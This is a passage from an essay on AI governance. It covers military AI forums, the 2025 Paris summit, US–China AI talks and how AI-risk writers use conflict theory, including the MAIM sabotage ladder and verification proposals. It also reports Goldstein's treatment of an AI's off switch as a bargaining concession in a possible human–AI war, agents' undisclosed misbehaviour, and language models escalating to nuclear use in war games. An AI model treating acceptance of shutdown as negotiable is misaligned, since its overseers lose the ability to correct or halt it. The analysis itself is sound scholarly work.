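REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, has also struggled to keep the support of the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summit series in 2023. The United States and China both endorsed that year's call to action, but only the United States endorsed the 2024 document. Before the third summit, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, the host, worked with France, Kenya and Pakistan to hold five regional consultations, according to UNIDIR's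 *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). Despite this wider consultation, neither the United States nor China joined the 2026 declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

The guest lists differ as well. The British government's list of participants at Bletchley included the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Open Philanthropy, but apparently no European peace research institute. In A Coruña, two members of SIPRI's programme on AI governance spoke on panels. The A Coruña and Delhi summits both took place in February 2026, so anyone who wanted to follow both subjects had to attend two summits that month.

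The Security Council is the main exception. In 2023 it heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and in September 2025 from Yoshua Bengio. Bruun and colleagues report that states at the 2025 debate discussed both misuse and loss of human control. But a debate lasts a day, and a researcher who gives a short speech to diplomats has little chance to work with the arms control experts who advise them.

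### A civilian model in an army's hands

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, a language model that Meta lets anyone download. They designed the adapted model, ChatBIT, to gather and analyse military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. A few days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

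Suppose a company releases a much more capable model in the same way, and a foreign army trains it further to suggest targets to commanders. Several forums cover parts of this case, but none covers all of it.

When the company releases the model in Europe, the AI Act applies. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, under which the developer of a model this powerful assesses four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An army's use of the model to choose targets for ordinary missiles does not clearly come under any of these. Signing the code is also voluntary. Meta refused, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese company had signed by January 2026.

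The AI Act's military exemption covers systems that an army has adapted, including those originally sold for civilian use. Boulanin and colleagues write that the Global Digital Compact negotiations largely excluded the question of how civilian AI becomes a weapon, because military uses were out of scope. The UN's Scientific Panel is also restricted to non-military uses.

On the military side, the army should keep people responsible for what the system does, according to the REAIM principles. These principles are not binding, and little in them applies to a company in another country that released the original model. The CCW talks would cover the system if it selected and attacked targets itself, but not if it only advised an officer. The General Assembly's talks on military AI are the best fit, but the states taking part have not agreed on what the talks should achieve.

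As a result, neither forum is clearly responsible for asking whether the company should have released the model, given what armies might do with it, or what tests the adapted version should pass before an army relies on it. Further training can remove safeguards the developer built in, so the developer's test results may no longer hold. Alignment researchers would know how to check for lost safeguards, but they are unlikely to be at REAIM.

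Hardware has the same problem. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, says it opposes any use of its products as weapons. Boulanin and colleagues point out that armed forces have still used its drones on a massive scale, especially in Ukraine.

Civilian AI rules affect armies indirectly. The Atlantic Council advised defence officials to follow civilian regulation of AI because it affects companies whose products have both civilian and military uses. If a company tests a model for loss of control and then sells it to an army, the army benefits from the test. But the army gets no such benefit if the developer ignores the rules, and it can lose some of the benefit by training the model further.

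Companies and governments are making civilian and military AI harder to separate. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* describes how some of the largest technology companies have become key suppliers to armed forces. In October 2025 the European Commission listed defence among eleven sectors where it wants to speed up the use of AI. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's practice of keeping military and civilian AI apart. The EU now promotes AI in both areas, although its AI Act covers only civilian uses.

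A single forum for all AI would probably be worse than separate ones, because a government that objected to limits on drones could hold up rules for chatbots. Boulanin and colleagues more modestly propose that international organisations coordinate better, so that institutional silos do not restrict their work. For example, the Scientific Panel could publish its findings on civilian models that anyone can download, and diplomats working on military AI could use those findings without changing either body's mandate.

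### The Paris summit of 2025

The AI Safety Summits, which Britain started at Bletchley in 2023, were a suitable forum for the AI existential risk community. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. France, with India's help, hosted the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit.

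Bruun and colleagues describe the new name as a deliberate move away from frontier AI and the catastrophic risks of artificial general intelligence. The organisers asked how countries could share AI more equally, how to protect freedoms, and how AI could serve the public interest. Safety stayed on the agenda, alongside trustworthiness, diversity and sustainability.

People who had wanted commitments on advanced AI were dismayed. Bengio had led the first *International AI Safety Report*, modelled on the UN climate panel's reports, but had to discuss it at side events instead of presenting it in the official programme. Companies also had no clear occasion in the programme to report on the promises they had made in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the final declaration.

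Others on the AI safety side were just as blunt. Shakeel Hashim's article in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer* was headlined "The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI summit". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and argued that governments needed to move faster because AI systems might soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". To someone who expects such systems within two or three years, a summit devoted mostly to other subjects wastes one of the few chances to prepare.

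Longtime critics of the focus on advanced AI welcomed the change. They thought earlier summits had spent their time on a hypothetical disaster while people were already being harmed. Now they could discuss how much energy large models use and how biased and unreliable they can be outside the English-speaking world. They also liked the EU's announcement of new public money for AI research, since companies were funding so much of it.

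Sixty-two states, including China, supported the declaration, as did the African Union and the EU. It had six priorities, among them narrowing digital divides, preventing a few companies from dominating the market, and making AI sustainable. The words "safe" and "secure" appeared in one of them, alongside "open", "inclusive" and "ethical".

Britain and the United States did not sign, but this was hardly a victory for the Future of Life Institute. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and most observers attributed the American refusal to the new administration's dislike of regulation. Britain cited national security and "global governance". Some commentators thought it disapproved of the change of agenda, while others suspected it wanted to stay close to Washington.

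Peace researchers were not one of the two sides in Paris. Bruun and colleagues report both reactions without choosing between them. But the priorities that won, such as access for poorer countries and less concentration of economic power, are close to what followers of Galtung call positive peace. War was marginal to both agendas. Some governments adopted a declaration in Paris on human control of AI-enabled weapons, but it was separate from the document on general AI.

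The loss for AI safety was smaller than it looked at the time. Five months later, independent experts finished the EU's code of practice, which calls for developers to assess loss of control by default. A legal regime with an enforcement agency matters more than a paragraph in a summit declaration, as long as the EU resists pressure to weaken it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it, which some commentators attributed to lobbying by the United States and by companies.

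### Washington and Beijing

Some peace researchers have begun to raise frontier AI in forums on military AI. In October 2025, SIPRI held a public webinar on what might happen when large numbers of AI agents interact, with speakers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Google DeepMind and a laboratory at Berkeley. Four months later, in A Coruña, Vincent Boulanin drew on his work on advanced AI to discuss whether agents pose a new kind of danger to international security. Thomas Greminger, the director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, addressed both frontier and military AI in an August 2026 article, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. It quotes the 2023 statement on extinction, raises concerns about autonomous weapons, and calls existing governance efforts "mostly disjointed and reactive".

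Greminger hoped that the United States and China would cooperate out of self-preservation. The two countries had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers a failure. The Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese delegation came mostly from the foreign ministry. In November 2024, however, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

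Analysts disagreed about what a second attempt at talks should cover. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wanted a modest exchange of technical good practice, with no arms control deal. They would have left out export controls and open-source policy, and they urged both governments to send senior officials and experts. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the talks to cover loss of control and to begin addressing how to slow AI development. Tsinghua CISS, a security centre at a Beijing university, suggested organising the talks around the risk categories in the *International AI Safety Report*, a text from the AI safety world, starting with misuse by non-state groups.

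The proposal that best combined the two fields' fears came from an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese security experts. AsiaOne's *US, China security experps propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their scenario, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, and the targeted government has minutes to decide whether the other government attacked it. Alignment researchers could study how to prevent the loss of control that starts the crisis, and peace researchers could study how to keep human misjudgement from turning it into a war.

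Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington on 24 September 2026. Afterwards the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". The Chinese version called them an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the two versions differ less than their wording suggests. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports in the same story as the AI dialogue. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders did not sign a formal agreement on AI.

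In SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), Lora Saalman and Fei Su want the follow-up talks due in November to build on what the summit achieved. They find that the main changes were in the summit's format and participants. Biden and Xi had discussed AI on the sidelines of regional meetings, and officials from the foreign ministry and the State Department dominated both delegations. Trump and Xi met for dedicated summits with many more trade officials, and more than twenty chief executives came to the state dinner in September. Saalman and Su think this allowed the leaders to deal with more concrete mechanisms. They also note that Xi travelled straight to Washington while the UN General Assembly was meeting in New York, although China often stresses its support for the UN.

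The talks therefore take place outside both fields' usual forums. The two governments held their first AI dialogue as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. Arms control specialists mostly know people in foreign ministries, so they may have few contacts in a forum that finally covers both their subject and frontier AI, while AI companies are much better placed there.

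On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Both topics come from the AI safety agenda. A week later the talks had yet to take place, and neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). No result seems to have become public by early December.

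Those details largely determine whether a hotline is useful. Suppose an agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese power grid. The company has to notice and tell Washington, which has to decide the incident is serious enough to report. Somebody in Beijing then has to answer, and their superiors have to believe the explanation. Any of these steps can fail. OpenAI took months to discover and disclose some of its agents' misbehaviour in 2026. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

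Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to tell each other at once about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. Both sides knew what kind of event that was, but an "AI incident" could be anything from a leaked database to an attack on early-warning satellites. Two governments making a similar agreement about AI would need to set a threshold for reporting. If it is too low, officials will get used to ignoring alerts, and if it is too high, the warning may come after the other side has started to respond.

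Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that worries about military AI and AI safety have together created momentum for cooperation, which has already made modest progress on nuclear risks outside traditional arms control. The institute, at the University of Pennsylvania, has started a project to find further measures that Washington and Beijing might accept. The survival of the agreement on nuclear decisions after a change of American president would support the paper's argument, although a promise to keep humans in charge requires little of either side when neither plans to do otherwise.

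### Companies at the table

Governments can't run an incident channel without the companies whose models cause the incidents. They also need companies for military AI, because private firms build most of the systems and sometimes operate them. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun accept this in SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), but warn that companies' participation in policy talks can become undue influence over the rules.

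The talks on military AI have sought industry's involvement from the start. REAIM has always included companies, and its 2026 outcome document urges states to work with them more closely. The General Assembly asked companies for their views in 2024. States insist that decisions about governance remain theirs alone, but Blanchard and Bruun reply that formal control does not guarantee independent judgement. They argue that officials also need "informed authority", meaning enough knowledge to set the terms on which companies take part and to assess what companies tell them.

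A company might tell delegates that no one can build a targeting system that explains each of its recommendations. That claim may be true of every current system or only of the company's product, or it may mean that explanations would be expensive. A delegate who cannot tell which is the case may drop a requirement for explanations even if no lobbyist asked for the change.

People outside peace research share the worry. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry influence on American AI policy could work against the public interest. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps the industry's interference and how governments go along with it. But the AI existential risk community is in a more awkward position than SIPRI, because companies employ many alignment researchers and own the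 models they need to study. Even if a safety specialist from Anthropic gives a minister honest and alarming advice, the minister is still hearing it from a company with products to sell. Peace researchers are used to treating arms manufacturers as interested parties, and they would probably treat AI laboratories the same way, including those whose staff are sincerely frightened.

Keeping technical people out would leave delegates even more dependent on the companies' claims. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that AI researchers should be involved at every stage of regulation, and proposes defining AI-enabled autonomous weapons by how they behave. Academics without a contract at stake could give delegates a second opinion, as could public bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models itself.

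The next opportunity for the two communities to meet is in Geneva, at the structured dialogues on military AI that the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for on 30 October 2026. States are due to discuss what they want to achieve at these dialogues, which will take place in 2027 and 2028. A large AI company can easily afford to send someone to every session. A peace institute that depends on project grants will need a funder willing to pay for it to attend, and an alignment laboratory will first have to decide that talks on military AI are worth its time.

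## Which conflict theory AI safety borrowed

People who worry about existential risk from AI have written a good deal about war, especially about how a race to build superintelligence could start one. They have taken most of their conflict theory from American political scientists and nuclear strategists, and little from the peace institutes of Scandinavia and Germany.

Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, came to AI governance from conflict research. At Berkeley and Yale he studied why states fight, including how much reputation matters and whether trade makes them more peaceful. In 2014 he published on trade and peace in Galtung's old journal, the *Journal of Peace Research*. He then moved to Bostrom's institute at Oxford to work on AI, and later to Google DeepMind. AI governance therefore had a link to quantitative peace research from early on, though Dafoe's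 training was in American political science.

### Why states fight when both would lose

AI researchers borrow most directly from a theory by the political scientist James Fearon. War is destructive, so two governments that fight and then settle could both have done better by agreeing to the same settlement beforehand. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops them from doing so. Suppose two countries have equal chances of winning a disputed territory, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent of the original value, from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40 per cent is better for both than war.

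Fearon sets aside leaders who are irrational and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the harm, although he thinks the second kind matter a great deal in practice. For rational governments he finds two convincing explanations. The first is private information. A government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has a reason to exaggerate both, so the rival cannot rely on what it says. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one of them would later have a reason to break the deal and nobody could stop it. Fearon also considers prizes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less persuasive because governments can usually offer something else in compensation. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are commitment problems too.

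A commitment problem can make a declining state start a war that neither side wants. Suppose a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, dispute a prize worth 100 now and 400 later. B has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war now but only 10 per cent later. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and whoever wins a war now keeps the prize in both periods.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.4 × 500 − 10, or 190. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole prize for the present, or 100. But later B could get only 0.1 × 400 − 10, or 30, by fighting, so A would have no reason to offer more than 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to B, so B attacks.

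| B's choice | Now | Later | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 40 | 160 | 190, after the cost of war |
| Peace, with B's later chance at 10% | up to 100 | 30 | up to 130 |
| Peace, with B's later chance held at 40% | up to 100 | 150 | up to 250 |

The war is wasteful for A too. A can expect 0.6 × 500 − 10, or 290, from fighting, so the two sides together get 480 from a prize worth 500. Any deal that gave B between 190 and 210 would leave neither side worse off than war would. A could promise B the whole prize now and 100 later, but once B is weak, A can break the promise and offer 30. B knows this, so it can't rely on the promise even if A means it.

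An agreement that keeps B's later chance at 40 per cent removes the problem. B could then get 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150 by fighting later, so A has to offer at least that much. If A also gives B between 40 and 60 of the present prize, both do at least as well as in a war. A gains by accepting a limit on its own growth, which is the main argument for arms control in this model.

The result depends mainly on two numbers, the size of the future prize and B's later chance of winning. If the prize were 100 in both periods, war now would give B only 70, and A could easily offer B enough to prevent it. B also has no reason to attack if its later chance of winning stays at 25 per cent or more. The model therefore predicts war only if the future prize is much larger than the present one and B expects to become very weak. Someone who believes that superintelligence is coming soon is likely to accept both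 conditions, while someone who expects AI to spread slowly may accept neither.

### The same problem with superintelligence

In the best-known application of this logic to AI, A is a country about to build superintelligence and B is its rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that B would have a strong reason to stop the project in time. If A kept control of the system, it could dominate B, and if A lost control, the system could destroy them both. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

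They expect the threat of sabotage to produce a stalemate that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rival's options form a ladder:

1. It spies on the developers.
2. It secretly damages the project, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
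4. It bombs them.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already roughly how things stand between the great powers, because data centres are large, visible and hard to protect. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the stalemate from turning into a war, they recommend that governments make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

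They cite Fearon's article at the phrase "preventive action" but do not go through his model. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does go through it and reaches what it calls essentially their argument. A superintelligent AI might give the country that owns it such an advantage that no other country could punish that country for breaking its word. Rivals might be happy to let the owner have the technology if it could guarantee to share the benefits, but it cannot give that guarantee.

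The rest of the proposal's strategic thinking is also mostly American and mostly nuclear. Hendrycks and colleagues take the phrase "thinking about the unthinkable" from Herman Kahn and compare limits on fortified data centres to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They also recall that Bertrand Russell, who later wrote the manifesto that led to Pugwash, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

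Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use similar premises to argue against a race. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. A rival would then have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. Loss of control would be more likely and more damaging, because only a system that improved extremely fast could give such an advantage. Even a project that avoided war and stayed under control would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. They conclude that anyone who accepts the premises behind the case for racing should want to avoid a race.

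Rapoport saw the nuclear stand-off as close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman say superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, because each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints these last two payoffs in the reverse of the usual order, but their argument requires this reading.) If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). With these payoffs, a country should hold back whenever q is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent, so a treaty needs very little verification.

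Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it does not build it, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which American leaders consider just as bad as losing control, so they build it. A treaty would stop them only if it cut the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent, which means they would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not. The worked example above requires similar confidence. If A gives B 60 now, the most it can give, B has to be at least 83 per cent sure that A will keep the agreement. Whether superintelligence is a trust dilemma with an easy solution depends on how much a government thinks it would gain by winning, and the paper assumes a small gain.

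In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, applies the model to a conflict between people and AI systems. He focuses on systems about as powerful as people, because a much more powerful system would not need to bargain. Goldstein expects both of Fearon's mechanisms to be unusually strong in such a conflict. An AI system's test scores are hard to convert into a chance of winning a war, and the two sides might analyse the same evidence differently. AI systems would also keep getting stronger, so people could not trust them to keep a bargain they made when they were weaker.

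The off switch illustrates Goldstein's commitment problem. People might offer AI systems some rights in return for accepting a switch, but an AI that accepted would then have less power to defend those rights. Alignment researchers usually treat the switch as a design problem, while Goldstein treats it as a concession in a negotiation.

Goldstein's third cause of war comes from Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies limit their wars by stopping at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. These boundaries work best when each side has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that we could spare in return for them sparing ours, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein's remedies include limits on how fast AI improves, trade between people and AI systems, and perhaps a territory for AI systems, such as Antarctica.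 These ideas depend on AI systems having stable goals and acting as a group, so they are much more speculative than ideas about a quarrel between two governments.

### Would sabotage keep the peace?

Mutual destruction was a fairly clear threat, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. A "destabilising" AI project is much harder to recognise, because companies improve their models in many small steps and the same training run may produce both a better programming assistant and a more dangerous weapon. B has one obvious moment to act in the worked example, but a real government would have to guess when its last chance had come. It might strike a project that was no threat, or wait too long.

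Secrecy creates another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. But a government that blames its own engineers for a failed run has no new reason to fear its rival. They also say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, which is hard to achieve if the sabotage looks like an accident. Even an open attack might only delay the system, since its developers would still know how to build it.

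*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the stand-off would become dangerously unstable if developers protected their projects so well against hackers and other saboteurs that only missiles remained as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues would like governments to agree not to fortify their data centres. But they also recommend good security against thieves and terrorists, which companies need to keep their models from being stolen. It would be hard to provide that security while leaving the data centres open to Chinese intelligence.

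Fearon himself doubts that a country would need to attack. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, he argues that nuclear weapons already protect weak countries from strong ones. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of America's population. Before the nuclear age, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it, but North Korea's nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

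An AI system could remove that protection only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. In his chapter, Fearon calls both unlikely. Submarines, mobile launchers and decoys make a first strike enormously complicated, and nobody could rehearse it. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle in small bombs instead. In the worked example, B's later chance of keeping what matters most would stay well above 25 per cent, so B would have no reason to attack. Fearon worries more about AI that helps small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust.

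This answers only half of the case for sabotage, because B might also attack if it expected A to lose control of its AI. Fearon writes that he has no considered views on AI systems that threaten the world with their own agency. In another chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI. A government could therefore start a preventive war to stop a superweapon that would never have worked.

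Mueller's advice for averting such attacks also conflicts with MAIM. One of his options for protecting a project is to harden and hide its AI facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues want the facilities to stay vulnerable so that the fear of attack stops the project.

The collection is also an example of AI risk money reaching conflict researchers. RAND lists Jaan Tallinn, Longview and Open Philanthropy among the donors to the initiative that helped commission it, and says donors do not influence findings. The money went to American security scholars, as such grants usually do, and one of them used it to challenge a central assumption of the race.

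Hendrycks and colleagues defend MAIM by saying that they are describing a situation, not recommending attacks. They do not expect the stalemate to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage will push governments to accept inspections, and that governments will later develop superintelligence slowly and together. But an arms control treaty would need inspections too, so both approaches depend on whether a country can check what its rival is doing.

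### Checking that a rival has stopped

Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but a government will refuse inspections that could also expose its military secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two American political scientists, argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is so rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since added that arms control is easier when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not used throughout the economy and the armed forces.

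AI in general fails on both counts. In their chapter for RAND, Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control and suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel instead. Members would mark military AI systems with watermarks or separate hardware that others could check, and companies would join to keep access to valuable markets.

Katzke and Futerman use the same theory to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that a treaty on all AI would fail, but say that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and that no economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed. Satellites could find the buildings, while auditors, whistleblowers and devices on the chips could help show what was happening inside. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Their argument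 seems right for a secret, isolated state project, but it is less convincing for a company that approaches superintelligence through a series of commercial products, trained in data centres that also serve customers.

Most other proposals also start with chips, because chips are physical and few companies can make them. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would limit the computing power used to train a model and require monitoring of large chip clusters. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that report their location and cameras that reveal tampering. They also imagine an AI inspector that examines a rival's code and reports only whether the site is building a forbidden model, so no foreigner sees the code. Both governments would first have to trust the inspector, and making an AI trustworthy is itself an alignment problem.

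Nuclear inspectors have solved a similar problem with simpler equipment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could distinguish them with a neutron detector, which revealed little else about the missiles. No comparable measurement can yet show whether an AI model is dangerous, and researchers who study the internals of neural networks have not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

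### What peace research has to offer

Peace researchers and their allies worked on the same problem during the Cold War, when each side feared that the other was about to get ahead. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start reducing tension without a treaty, which he called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). One government announces a small concession, invites the other to respond, and carries out the concession on schedule even if it gets no reply. Each step should be easy to check and too small to endanger the country, which keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first government answers firmly but only to the same degree.

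John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Within two months the Americans, Soviets and British had signed a treaty banning such tests. But they had been negotiating for years and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened them, so the speech may not have made much difference. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in 1985 for about a year and a half, while the United States went on testing.

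In Fearon's terms, GRIT mainly helps with private information. A government that gives up something valuable shows that it is less hostile than its rival feared. This does not solve the commitment problem, because a government can be sincere today and still exploit its strength later. Moving in small steps may help a little with that problem. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational states can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, while a sudden one is more dangerous. An exchange of small limits that slowed AI development could therefore reduce the danger without freezing the balance of power. But if both sides believe that a lead of a few months could be decisive, it is hard to find steps that are small enough to be safe and large enough to impress the other side.

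Common security deals more directly with commitment. The idea that enemies can be safe only together became well known through a 1982 report by an international commission led by Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister. Its members included Soviet and American officials and Egon Bahr, who became director of IFSH in 1984. The commission proposed removing battlefield nuclear weapons from a zone about 150 kilometres deep on each side of the border between the two alliances. Commanders near the border might otherwise have had to fire such weapons or lose them to an advancing army. Moving them back would have given both sides more time without requiring either to trust the other's intentions.

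West German and Danish peace researchers, some of them at IFSH, took this further in the 1980s. They wanted armies that could defend their own territory but not invade anyone else's, with many anti-tank weapons, for example, and few tanks. A country with such an army would not have to promise to stay peaceful, because its neighbours could count its tanks and see that it was unable to invade. The agreement in the worked example is close to this, because it relies on limiting what A can do. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe similarly limited tanks, artillery and aircraft to make a surprise attack harder.

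It is unclear what the AI equivalent would be. A tank is a poor defensive weapon in some positions, but a model that finds weaknesses in software can help a defender and an attacker equally well. The nearest proposal is the joint off switch, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention in a single line. It would let two countries halt each other's largest training runs without bombing a data centre.

Confidence-building measures are less demanding than treaties. Under the Helsinki agreement of 1975, European states gave each other three weeks' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice period to six weeks and accepted inspections they could not refuse. Governments could similarly announce very large training runs in advance, or tell each other which safety tests a model had passed. Fujimoto and Benz think such measures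 may suit AI better than treaties for now, because governments are still working out what they want from AI.

AI papers on these questions largely leave this tradition out. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites neither Osgood nor the Palme Commission among its 52 references, and neither appears in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* or Goldstein's paper. Other kinds of peace research do appear. *The Manhattan Trap* cites an article on arms races from the *Journal of Peace Research* and quotes the physicist Allan Krass on the limits of verification, from a book he wrote for SIPRI. Goldstein uses Kenneth Boulding's idea that a country's strength declines with distance from home, and wants to connect research on war with AI safety.

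The claim that AI safety borrowed American theory is therefore mostly right for these papers, but nationality is not the best way to describe the difference, since Osgood and Boulding worked in the United States and European journals publish bargaining models. AI researchers have adopted theories about what rational governments do when they cannot trust each other, and have mostly passed over work on how governments build trust. That choice makes some sense if the decisive events are only a few years away, because trust usually takes longer to develop.

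### Nuclear lessons and a meeting at Asilomar

McNamara (2024) applies Osgood's idea to AI in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. McNamara suggests that the EU could start a GRIT process, because it cares less about military advantage than the other AI powers do and would benefit if the race slowed down. The paper takes the concept from an article on Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War, not from Osgood's book. The suggestion's obvious weakness is that the United States and China have little reason to answer a concession from a power that is already behind.

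McNamara is more doubtful about other nuclear comparisons. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments owned the bomb, and many AI technologies are easy to copy once invented, unlike nuclear weapons. A worldwide treaty could stigmatize dangerous AI, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did new nuclear arsenals, but governments would first have to agree on which of AI's many dangers to prioritize. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force about 25 years after the first bomb. McNamara still thinks the history is useful, partly as a warning about arms races.

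Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, know these objections and choose the nuclear comparison anyway. Nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits they could check, and AI researchers already understand its basic ideas. Their paper, published at one of the main machine learning conferences, argues that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research because diplomats cannot define the technical problems alone. As evidence of the danger, they cite experiments in which language models played national leaders. All five models in one study tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. These experiments show only how models behave in games. Officials would probably not give a model a national leader's authority, but they might well ask it for advice.

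Arms control specialists have made a similar approach from their side. On 8 and 9 April 2026, the American James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and weapons laboratories to Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering, and the Future of Life Institute held an AI conference there in 2017. The organisers of the 2026 meeting, who describe it in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026), wanted to agree on restraint before armies and weapons programmes came to depend on AI.

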